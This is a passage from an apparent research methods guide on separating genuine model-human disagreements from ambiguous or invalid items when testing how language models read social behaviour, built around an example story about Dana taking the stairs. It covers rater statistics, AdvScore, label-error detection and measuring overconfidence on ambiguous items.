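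## How to separate genuine splits from ambiguous and invalid items

The example search over 10,000 versions of the Dana story flagged 1,015 items. Only 270 were genuine splits, while 500 were ambiguous, 160 were invalid, and 85 were plain items on which the model had made a mistake. Four checks remove most of the unwanted items, and it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work.

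| Order | Check | What it mainly removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat and paraphrase the question to the model | Slips, and answers that depend on the wording |
| 2 | Ask the model about the facts of the story | Task-load failures |
| 3 | Ask fresh raters how they read the behaviour | Ambiguous items and wrong reference answers |
| 4 | Ask for reasons | Contradictory stories, broken questions and careless answers |

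The first two checks need only the model, so they can cover every flagged item. Asking for reasons comes last because it takes people the most time.

### Asking the model again

Repeating the question in fresh conversations should remove nearly all of the 85 slips, but it can't show whether the model's reading depends on some detail of the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects answers to factual and mathematical questions by giving 13 models several paraphrases of each question. The models always chose their most probable answer, so only the wording could change the result. Overall accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst cases, the original wording and the majority of the versions gave different results on 23% of the questions, and 47% of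 the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results.

The newest models in that study were from 2025, and newer ones look steadier on moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs. With only ten pairs, though, a model that changed its verdict on one pair in five would still do this well more than a third of the time.

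A paraphrase is useful only if it keeps the meaning. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the new versions and discarded near copies. The same model then judged whether each version asked for the same information, and a small language-inference model checked that the two versions implied each other. People agreed with the results on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. These checks would be less reliable for the Dana story. "Spots Tom" would probably pass as a paraphrase of "sees Tom", although it may suggest that Dana was looking for him. The fresh raters should therefore see the paraphrases too, and each rater should read only one version.

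A workable rule is to ask the model ten times, in several wordings, and keep the item if it gives the same reading at least nine times. If the answers are independent, a model that gives a reading 95% of the time has a 91% chance of passing, and a model that gives it 60% of the time has a 5% chance.

### Asking about the facts

Before treating "avoidance" as the model's reading of Dana, we should check that it has followed the story by asking whether Dana saw Tom and how often she has taken the stairs this month. We should ask these questions in separate conversations, because asking them first would draw the model's attention to the facts that matter. If the model gets one wrong, we can shorten the story and try again.

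Judging by *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, this check matters most for questions about goals. The paper's questions about people's actions around the house are about either beliefs or goals. Working from the story alone, GPT-4o got 85% of the belief questions right but 44% of the goal questions. With a verified record of events, those scores rose to 91% and 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 52% to 89% on the goal questions.

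The researchers also inspected 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong, half of them from a second benchmark. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete, and in the other 27 the model drew the wrong conclusion from a correct record. In one of those 27, a woman called Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and the model concluded that she had been looking for chips. That is a promising candidate for a genuine split. But people match the official answers to the household questions only 82.5% of the time, so they may also reject the official answer to some of the 27.

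A model can also get every stated fact right and still miss something that people take for granted, as GPT-4 did with Ullman's transparent containers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such gaps to learning about the world only from text. Asking the model "Can Sam see what is in the bag?" would reveal the gap. The item can still be a genuine split if people agree and the model's answer is stable, but the model's mistake is then about what can be seen through the bag rather than about how Sam thinks.

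People should answer the factual questions too, after giving their reading. This identifies raters who weren't paying attention without excluding those who understood the story but read Dana differently.

### How many raters

Suppose 95% of people share one reading of each genuine split, and people divide evenly on each ambiguous item between the model's reading and one other. Three fresh raters read every item, and we keep only the items on which all three reject the model's reading. A genuine split is then kept with probability 0.95³ and an ambiguous item with probability 0.5³. That leaves about 231 of the 270 genuine splits and 62 of the 500 ambiguous items, so about a fifth of the items kept are still ambiguous.

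If at least nine of ten raters must reject the model's reading, about 247 genuine splits and 5 ambiguous items pass. Allowing one dissenter keeps more of the genuine splits, and an evenly divided item is still much less likely to pass.

| People who reject the model's reading | All of 3 raters | At least 9 of 10 | At least 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 22% | 5% | 0.4% |
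| 70% | 34% | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 51% | 38% | 21% |
| 90% | 73% | 74% | 68% |
| 95% | 86% | 91% | 92% |

Real ambiguous items won't all divide people evenly. An item that leans 70 to 30 against the model passes the ten-rater rule 15% of the time. If 300 of the 500 ambiguous items leaned this way, 47 of the 500 would pass instead of 5. Using twenty raters would reduce that to about 11.

When 70% of people reject the model's reading of an item and 30% share it, whether the item belongs on the list depends on how much agreement the researcher wants. Discarded items are also useful because they can show whether a model commits to one reading where people don't.

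Having ten raters read each of these 770 items would take 7,700 readings. The researcher can avoid about 40% of them by dropping an item as soon as two raters side with the model, since it can then no longer reach nine votes. An evenly divided item drops out after about four readings on average. This rule keeps the same items as collecting all ten readings would.

When an item has more than two possible answers, the nine votes should all go to the same reading. If the model answers "avoidance" and ten raters divide evenly between "habit" and "showing off", all ten have rejected the model's reading, but they haven't agreed on another.

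The same raters will remove most items that are invalid because the reference answer is wrong, since they will agree with the model. Contradictory stories are harder to catch, because ten people may well choose the same least bad answer to a story with a locked staircase. Adding an option such as "something is wrong with this story" would help.

### Why the same raters can't measure the gap

The votes used to select an item shouldn't also be used to measure the gap between the model and people. Under the ten-rater rule, every selected item has at least nine votes against the model, regardless of what people in general think.

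Among the items that pass selection, an average of 97% of votes on genuine splits go against the model, close to the true 95%. The average is 92% for items that lean 70 to 30 and 91% for evenly divided items. All three groups look like near-unanimous disagreement with the model because these averages come from the same votes used to select the items. With ten new raters, the evenly divided items would fall back to about 50%.

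Engstrom and colleagues worked out how this problem shrinks as the number of raters grows. In a simplified version of their image example, researchers try to match a good collection by choosing images with suitable ratings from a poorer pool. The images they choose are then a mixture:

share that resembles the good collection = *n* / (*n* + α + β)

The rest resembles the unfiltered pool. Here *n* is the number of raters per image, and α and β describe how quality varies in the pool. With α = β = 2, as in the illustration, the share rises from 71% with ten raters to 91% with forty, but it never reaches 100%.

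Averaging new raters' ratings gives an unbiased measure of the list but doesn't improve it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same principle to leaderboards, where the top model's score is partly luck. It ranks models on one half of the tasks and scores them on the other half, repeating this for 200 random divisions.

For the Dana stories, a researcher could recruit twenty people per item, use the first ten people's answers to decide whether to keep it, and estimate the gap from only the second ten. The target model should also answer again. Ten answers still give only a rough estimate for a single item, because nine votes out of ten are compatible with a true share from about 60% to 98%. The average across 250 items would be fairly precise, but publishing only the items that did best with the second ten would reintroduce selection bias.

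### AdvScore

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a single score that rewards a gap between people and models and is meant to penalise ambiguity. AdvScore builds on item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. The chance of a correct answer is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−γ(β − θ)))

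β is the skill of the person or model, and θ is the difficulty of the question. The third quantity, γ, is the question's *discriminability*, which says how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

The first part of the score is the margin between people and models:

μ = *P*(skilled people) − *P*(skilled models)

"Skilled" means above the average of one's own group, and the formula uses the mean skill of those members. The second part, δ, measures disagreement among experts, who are people more than one standard deviation above the human average. It is the average distance of their chances of success from the experts' mean. The third part is a bonus for questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones:

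κ = 1 − *e*^(−*I*)

*I* is the area under the curve γ²*P*(1 − *P*) across all levels of skill. That area works out to exactly γ, so κ = 1 − *e*^(−γ). Together the parts give:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

In this example, the question has a difficulty of 0.5. The mean skill is 1 for the skilled people and 0 for the skilled models, and three experts have skills of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The table gives the score for a clear version of the question and for one so ambiguous that skill hardly helps.

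| | Clear (γ = 2) | Ambiguous (γ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| People's chance of a correct answer | 0.731 | 0.5025 |
| Models' chance of a correct answer | 0.269 | 0.4975 |
| Margin μ | 0.462 | 0.005 |
| Expert disagreement δ | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Bonus κ | 0.865 | 0.020 |
| AdvScore | 0.83 | 0.005 |

For the clear question, the calculation is 0.462 / 1.038 × 1.865 = 0.83. The ambiguous question correctly scores almost zero, but not because of the discount for expert disagreement. When γ is close to zero, everyone's chance is about 0.5 regardless of skill, so the margin almost disappears. The measured disagreement does too, because the formula compares the experts' fitted chances instead of their actual answers.

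The discount is weak even when it applies. δ can't exceed 0.5, so it can never remove more than a third of the score. One published question asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, where the sky has several colours. People got it right 67% of the time and models 8%, yet it scored only 0.188. Sung and colleagues attribute the low score to ambiguity, but the question's δ of 0.106 lowers the score by only about a tenth. The small fitted margin, about 0.11 when calculated from the published score, explains most of the low score.

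A more serious problem for a search is that the margin has the same sign for every question in a dataset, because γ is always positive and the group with the higher mean skill always comes out ahead. One question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People answered it correctly 45% of the time and models 17%, but its score is −0.365 because the skilled models did better than the skilled people on the dataset as a whole. If a model reads most stories as people do but badly misreads a few, those few could therefore get a negative AdvScore, even though they are the items we want to find.

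AdvScore is better suited to comparing whole datasets. Sung and colleagues used it to evaluate AdvQA, a set of trivia questions that people wrote against live models. AdvQA scored 0.31, ahead of three older sets at 0.13, −0.07 and −0.21. The newest models in the comparison were from 2024, so these scores are out of date. Some of AdvQA's quality also comes from ordinary human checking. Teams of trivia experts answered the questions in eight tournaments that began with 30 questions each, and 182 questions remained after the teams commented on them.

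### What "correct" means for a reading

A trivia question has an answer that someone can look up, so β measures something like knowledge. To use AdvScore on the Dana stories, we would have to decide which reading counts as correct.

If we treat the majority's reading as correct, β measures how often a person agrees with the majority, and the "experts" are the people who agree with it most. Someone who reads the story about Dana carefully and reaches an unusual conclusion gets a low skill estimate. Agreement among the experts is then poor evidence that a story is clear, because we chose them for agreeing with the majority.

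*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards for human labels. Under the first, each item has one true label for everybody, and any other label is an error. Under the second, the true label can differ from person to person, and a label is an error if it doesn't match the person's own considered interpretation.

A search for splits needs something from each standard because it involves questions about both people in general and individuals. Counting votes can show whether most people reject the model's reading, but not whether the minority on an item were careless or saw something reasonable in the story.

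### Asking people for their reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate careless answers from reasonable differences. Four annotators labelled 500 language-inference items from a collection whose original labels conflicted. They could choose more than one label for an item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

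At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the label-explanation pairs for each item, including their own, without the writers' names. A label counts as an error if none of its explanations was still acceptable to the person who wrote it.

In one item, the text gives 5 or 6 cents as a possible low price for a newspaper preprint, and annotators had to judge the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the text leaves this open because it gives no upper limit, and everyone accepted their explanations. One answered that the statement follows from the text, but everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation. Another answered that the text contradicts the statement because it mentions cents and not dollars, but then withdrew the answer. By the definition, both withdrawn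 labels are errors, even though two of the other three annotators found the second one acceptable.

The 500 items received 878 different labels, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, so much of the original disagreement was reasonable. Removing annotators' labels that they themselves rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but this last increase is partly automatic, because removing labels that others reject is bound to raise agreement.

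When Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that self-checking tends to miss ambiguity. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus as other labels, but about a third lower odds of being rejected by the people who wrote them. The ninefold figure is partly circular, since Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the same annotations. But people evidently stand by their answers to ambiguous items, so self-checking catches careless answers, and ambiguity has to be detected from the vote.

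The four judges also differed in strictness. A typical judge approved about 90% of the explanations. By the fitted model, a judge one standard deviation stricter would approve 76%, and one standard deviation more lenient would approve 97%. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the same four people differed in which labels they tended to use. With so few annotators, the number of errors depends a good deal on who they are.

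### How well automatic detectors do

The whole VariErr procedure took the annotators a combined 20 minutes or so per item, so a program that could find the errors would save a lot of time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. *Average precision* is higher when the true errors are nearer the top of the list. The table also includes a newer result from *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025).

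| Ranking method | Average precision | True errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Best method based on training a small model | 22.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, rating its own explanations | 26.8 | 31 |
| GPT-4, rating the annotators' explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Judgements of the other three annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

The small model learns from the labels themselves, and a label looks suspicious if the model keeps giving it a low probability during training. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many annotators had chosen them and used the small model to break ties. This method scored 50.4, slightly better than the annotators' judgements.

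GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the other annotators did, but more than half of its top 100 were false alarms. Nearly all of these were acceptable labels on items with more than one acceptable label. So GPT-4 was good at finding disputed items but much worse at telling errors from reasonable minority views, which a search for genuine splits requires.

Stronger models would probably do better now, but results on this task are scarce. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, used VariErr's labels and explanations but not the later judgements.

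In the newer experiment, Zuo and colleagues had models write the explanations as well as judge them. The models produced explanations for nearly all of the three possible labels for each item, while the annotators had used an average of 1.76 labels per item.

Zuo and colleagues then trained small models on the annotators' labels and tested how well they predicted the answers of 100 crowdworkers on other items. Removing the labels that the models had flagged raised one small model's accuracy score (F1) from 0.58 to between 0.59 and 0.64, while removing those the annotators had withdrawn lowered it to 0.55. This doesn't show that models recognise errors better than the people who made them, because the crowdworkers may have made the same quick judgements that the annotators later withdrew. Removing the flagged labels also usually made the predictions slightly worse on a second measure, which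 compares the full spread of answers.

The result means we have to choose between people's first impressions and their considered readings as the reference. If we want to know how Tom's colleagues will take Dana's behaviour as they pass through the lobby, their first impressions are the right reference, even if they would revise them on reflection. Their considered readings are better for working out what the story supports.

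Other methods detect faulty questions instead of careless labels. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a signal much like Land and Bikel's. It flags questions on which models that do well elsewhere don't tend to do well. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. On one mathematics question, "$7.00" was marked wrong because the answer key had "$7". The method needs an answer key, and the paper recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

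They also had OpenAI's o1 review 100 mathematics questions, and 98% of those it called invalid were invalid. But about 28 of the roughly 30 invalid questions had grading faults like the one above, and only about one was ambiguous, so the test provides very little evidence about whether a model can recognise an ambiguous story.

Detectors like these are most useful for choosing which items people should review first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used models this way on two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic, where about 42% of the annotations were wrong. A reviewer who followed the models' suggestions could bring the annotations to 90% accuracy by checking 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. Letting a detector delete items would be riskier, because it could also delete genuine splits.

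### Judging the model's reason

To work for splits, the VariErr procedure only needs the model's reason included among the human ones. Suppose that in a story, Dana has taken the stairs every day since Tom joined the company. Nine of ten raters answer "avoidance", and one of them explains that she started when he arrived. The model answers "habit" because she does it every day.

Some weeks later, the raters judge all the reasons without knowing which came from the model. If they reject the model's reason because it ignores when the habit began, the item is a strong candidate for a genuine split. If most of them find it reasonable, the story is more ambiguous than the vote suggested. The earlier item about Greg's survey answers may have been ambiguous in this way, since the verifiers unanimously rejected the model's answer but might have accepted the logician's argument for it.

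The reasons also reveal faults that you can't see from the votes alone. A rater who answers "avoidance" because "the lift must be broken" has misunderstood the question. If several raters mention the locked door, they have found a contradiction. If the model's reason mentions a quarrel that isn't in the story, the model has probably lost track of the facts, even if it passed the earlier check.

Judges differ in strictness, so each judge's verdict on the model's reason should be compared with the same judge's verdicts on human reasons for the majority reading. The reasons should also be about equally long and plain, because a model can write a persuasive sentence in favour of almost any motive. The model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but that matters less here because the judges are assessing whether the reading is defensible.

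## Ambiguous behaviour as a test of how firmly a model commits

Searches for splits between models and people return many items on which people disagree with each other, and the checks described above discard them. They would discard the original Dana story, in which she sees Tom waiting at the lift and takes the stairs. Discarding it makes sense if the aim is to show that a model has misread her. But people ask chatbots about such cases, and a model that tells Tom she is definitely avoiding him claims more than the story supports, even if most readers think she probably is.

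### Disagreement that more raters don't remove

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that discarding items that annotators label differently wastes data, and that taking a majority vote hides reasonable answers. Plank uses *human label variation* to mean cases where the differing labels are all plausible, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the different views can't all hold.

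*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that raters' disagreements about language inference very often persisted with more ratings or a different amount of context. If the disagreements came mostly from carelessness, more ratings should have revealed a clear answer.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, tested this on a larger scale with a dataset called ChaosNLI. They took 3,113 inference items on which only three of five annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. The new annotators first had to pass a test on items with clear answers.

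Some items stayed divided. The new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise is "falling to safety". Others turned out to be fairly clear. In one story, a man sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols. Three of the original five annotators thought it was unclear whether he had seen Adrin preparing to fire, but 94 of the new 100 thought he had. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items from one source and 32% of those from the other. So discarding every three-to-two item also removes some that nearly everyone reads the same way.

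### What a divided item can't show

The argument for discarding these items is that they can't prove a model wrong. If readers split 52 to 48 on Dana's motive, about half of them agree with the model whichever answer it gives. In ChaosNLI, models matched the majority on about 90% of the items people agreed on most, but usually on less than 60% of those they agreed on least. The majority answer also changed on 14% of a sample of 200 items from the less settled source when another 100 people labelled them. Nie, Zhou and Bansal themselves doubt that improving models' accuracy on such items is useful.

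This is a good reason not to score a model's top answer on an item that divides readers. But we can still measure how readers split, and a second group of 100 will usually come within a few percentage points of the first. So we can check whether the model's confidence matches that split.

### A second kind of divergence

Suppose 60% of readers answer "avoidance" and 40% answer "habit", while the model puts 98% on "avoidance" and 2% on "habit". The top answers match, so this isn't a split. The distributions still differ, and *total variation distance* measures by how much:

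distance = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.98| + |0.40 − 0.02|) = 0.38

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) recommends calculating it separately for each item. The usual measure, *calibration*, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right over many items. If "right" means matching the majority, a model that is 100% sure of "avoidance" has no calibration error on this story. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use the same 60-to-40 case to show that a well-calibrated model can't necessarily predict disagreement.

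Measuring the distance takes more raters than finding a majority does. The last column below gives the average distance we would measure for a perfect model that puts exactly 60% on "avoidance". It is above zero only because the sampled raters don't always split exactly 60 to 40.

| Raters | Margin of error on a 60% share | Average distance for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points | 0.12 |
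| 25 | ±19 points | 0.08 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 0.04 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.02 |

Twenty-five raters are enough to show that 98% is too high, but we need 100 or more to distinguish a model that assigns 60% from one that assigns 75%. Estimating the model's distribution from a sample of its answers adds more error.

The distance between two groups of people is a useful baseline because it shows how much of a model's distance from people is due to sampling. Nie, Zhou and Bansal used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and found that two groups of 100 people were 0.04 to 0.07 apart, while the closest models were 0.21 to 0.31 from people. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, so only the method is still current.

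### Unsure readers and confident camps

A 60-to-40 vote can arise in two ways. All the readers may be unsure, with 60% leaning towards "avoidance". Or 60% may be confident that Dana is avoiding Tom and 40% equally confident that she isn't. To find out which, we have to ask people how likely they think each reading is, as well as which one they would choose.

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports test scenarios on which participants split between the two ends of the rating scale, often with high confidence. By contrast, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) found no clear splits in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They asked people how likely one event was to follow from another, for example how likely a girl's father was to read her a story after she looked pale. Each of the 210 items got 25 to 30 ratings from 0 to 100. A statistical test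 found no item on which the ratings formed two separate groups, although with so few raters it could easily miss a small second group.

Kamath and colleagues then asked eight reasoning models for the same ratings, 30 times per item. The models matched people fairly well on very likely and very unlikely events, but they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, though GPT-5 did so more than the others. New human raters did use the middle of the scale, and their average ratings for 30 of the items correlated at 0.98 with those of the first group.

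The models' ratings also varied less than people's on nearly every item. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, produced endless nonsense before it produced human-like variation. Giving the models personas to imitate had little effect, and more reasoning effort never significantly changed the middle rating for an item. These items are about what happens next, so the results apply to motives only by analogy.

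Low variation isn't a fault in itself, though. A model that rates "avoidance" at 60 in all 30 conversations is consistent and appropriately unsure. The fact that the models avoided middle ratings is better evidence that they committed too firmly.

### Stated probabilities, repeated answers and wording

The same model can look cautious or overconfident depending on how we measure its confidence. Suppose 60% of people think Dana is avoiding Tom, and the model always gives that reading a 60% probability. If we ask it for the most likely reading in 50 new conversations, it should answer "avoidance" nearly every time. If it does so in 49 of them, the repeated answers give a figure of 98%, which is 0.38 away from the human figure even though the model's stated probability matches it exactly. A count of repeated answers measures how stable the model's choice is, so we shouldn't treat it as the model's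 confidence.

Ni and colleagues compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They asked models either to state what share of annotators would choose a label or to name the most likely label ten times. On items that divided annotators, the stated shares were closer to the human split in 98% of the comparisons. The repeated answers usually identified the majority label more accurately.

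Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether reasoning helps models match the split in human judgements. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. For each dataset, they selected 200 items on which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The R1 models were further from the human split on average than chat models told to think step by step, on all five datasets and with or without worked examples in the prompt. Making the R1 models think for longer rarely helped.

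Step-by-step reasoning usually brought the chat models closer to people, so reasoning in general doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases on which two of the models differed. The R1 model's reasoning mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way, while the chat model's reasoning covered how people from different backgrounds might answer. Training on questions with a single correct answer is a plausible cause, but the study didn't test this directly.

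None of the methods did well on the divided items. Averaged over model sizes, the distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. Because of how Ni and colleagues chose these items, a program that always answered "half" would have been off by at most 0.17. The models weren't told that all the items were divided, so they couldn't be expected to answer "half" every time. But a small model trained on thousands of human labels averaged 0.15 or less on four of the five datasets. The language models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

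The wording of an answer is a third measure, and it can conflict with the other two. A model might write that Dana "may" be avoiding Tom, mention no other explanation and advise him to give her some space. The word "may" is cautious, but the advice makes sense only if she is avoiding him.

### Advice about unclear situations

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) examined wording and advice of this kind. They wrote 24 questions about romance, teachers and students, work, and friendship. One is about a supervisor who has been unusually cold in two meetings, although nothing explicit happened. In March 2025 they put each question once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash.

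Only 9 of the 72 answers left open what had happened. An answer counted as open if it acknowledged the uncertainty, did not settle on one reading and gave no advice that assumed one. Across all 72, only 29 answers (40%) settled on a single account, but 63 gave advice that assumed a reading, and 63 used cautious words while still favouring one explanation.

The strict standard may make the result look worse than it is. In one case, a friend hasn't repaid a debt, and Gemini recommends a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues object that this treats the situation as an awkwardness that can be repaired, but the advice would be sensible whether the friend had forgotten or was avoiding the subject. Favouring one explanation can also be reasonable if the evidence supports it. The study has no human answers for comparison, and many friends giving advice would probably fail the same standard.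 One researcher coded all the answers, with no second coder to compare with.

Half of the questions came from somebody involved in the situation and half from an outsider. The models built on the asker's suspicion in 13 of 36 answers to people involved and 7 of 36 to outsiders. They replaced the suggested reading with a different one in 3 answers to people involved and 6 to outsiders. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison is still worth repeating with more questions, because a model might read the same behaviour differently for Tom than for a colleague watching from across the lobby.

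### Asking again without new evidence

In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied which explanations models prefer and whether repeated questions make them more certain. They had models write short accounts of everyday episodes and kept 604 that seemed to allow both a friendly and an unfriendly reading. In one, Mark offers to help the narrator load a car, lifts one box in, sets it down quickly and goes to check his phone.

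Eight open-weight models first listed as many explanations as they could for an ambiguous behaviour. A scripted user then asked three more times what explained it. The user sounded more troubled each time and finally asked for a clear answer, but never added any facts about the episode. In some versions, the user began by describing symptoms of depression or social anxiety.

In the first lists, 30% of explanations were negative and 18% positive. The pattern reversed for explanations that bore on the narrator, with 18% favourable and 10% unfavourable. The models were more likely to suggest that Mark was stressed than that he disliked the person he was helping. The scoring rules contributed to this contrast, because any negative element made an explanation negative overall, while a reassuring, impersonal explanation could count as favourable to the narrator. When the user mentioned symptoms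 of depression, negative explanations rose to 39%, and those favourable to the narrator rose slightly, to 21%.

Another model rated how certain each explanation sounded. The table gives the averages for conversations in which the user mentioned no symptoms.

| Request | Possible | Likely | Highly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every plausible explanation | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| "What do you think explains" it? | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
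| Same question, user still unsettled | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Same question, user needs a clear answer | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Fong and colleagues conclude that commitment can grow while the evidence stays the same. The table supports this only weakly. The large change between the first two rows comes from asking for an opinion instead of a list. Over the next two requests, tentative explanations became somewhat more common, not less. Highly certain ones rose from 1.9% to 4.9%, but nearly all of the increase came from two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron 3 Super. In a fairer comparison, Fong and colleagues also asked the models the final question without the earlier conversation. The answers were less certain than those given after it, which suggests that repeated asking has some effect.

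The readings the models favoured changed more. By the last request, 37% of explanations were favourable to the narrator, about twice the share in the first lists. We can't tell whether that is too charitable, because two psychologists helped check the materials and the scoring, but no panel of people explained the same episodes. If 100 people explained even 50 of them, we could compare how favourable and how certain people's and models' readings are.

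### What an agreement filter removes

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had two psychology experts judge how much responsibility or blame a character in a social story deserved for a bad outcome. The experts chose high, medium, low or none. The researchers kept a question only if both experts chose the same level, which reduced the set from 8,800 questions to 7,639.

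The losses were uneven. The filter removed 17% of the questions based on real conflicts posted online, but 11% of those based on constructed vignettes. Among the vignettes, it removed about 15% of the questions in which one person might answer for another's conduct, such as a parent for a child, compared with 9% of those without such a relationship. The levels of blame in the vignettes changed too:

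| Level of blame | Questions before | Questions after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 583 | 556 | 5% |
| Medium | 733 | 550 | 25% |
| Low | 744 | 639 | 14% |
| None | 612 | 592 | 3% |

The "before" column counts one label per question even where the experts differed, so the percentages are approximate. But the pattern is what we would expect, because another careful judge might choose the level on either side of a middle one. Medium and low blame together fell from 55% of these questions to 51%. This slightly favours a model that tends towards extreme judgements, the tendency Kamath and colleagues found.

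Two raters are also too few to detect ambiguity, because they will agree half the time on a two-answer question that divides people evenly. They will also disagree 18% of the time on a question that 90% of people answer the same way, which causes clear questions to be removed. Keeping the individual ratings of the removed questions would let other researchers collect more ratings and find out which questions were really ambiguous.

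### Choosing items to fit the question

Showing that a model misreads behaviour requires items on which people agree, whereas testing whether it commits too firmly requires ambiguous items, many human ratings of each, and a stated probability from the model.

A large enough set of ambiguous items can also reveal a model's general leaning. If readers divide evenly between a kind motive and a hostile one on each of 100 stories, neither answer to any one story is wrong. But a model that chooses the hostile motive in 95 of them interprets people more harshly than readers as a group do.

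A test of commitment should also include items on which readers agree, because a model could do well on ambiguous items by always sounding unsure. Suppose 60% of readers answer "avoidance" to the original Dana story, but only 5% do once they learn that she has taken the stairs every day this month. A model that gives "avoidance" a 60% probability both times matches readers exactly on the first version and is off by 55 percentage points on the second.
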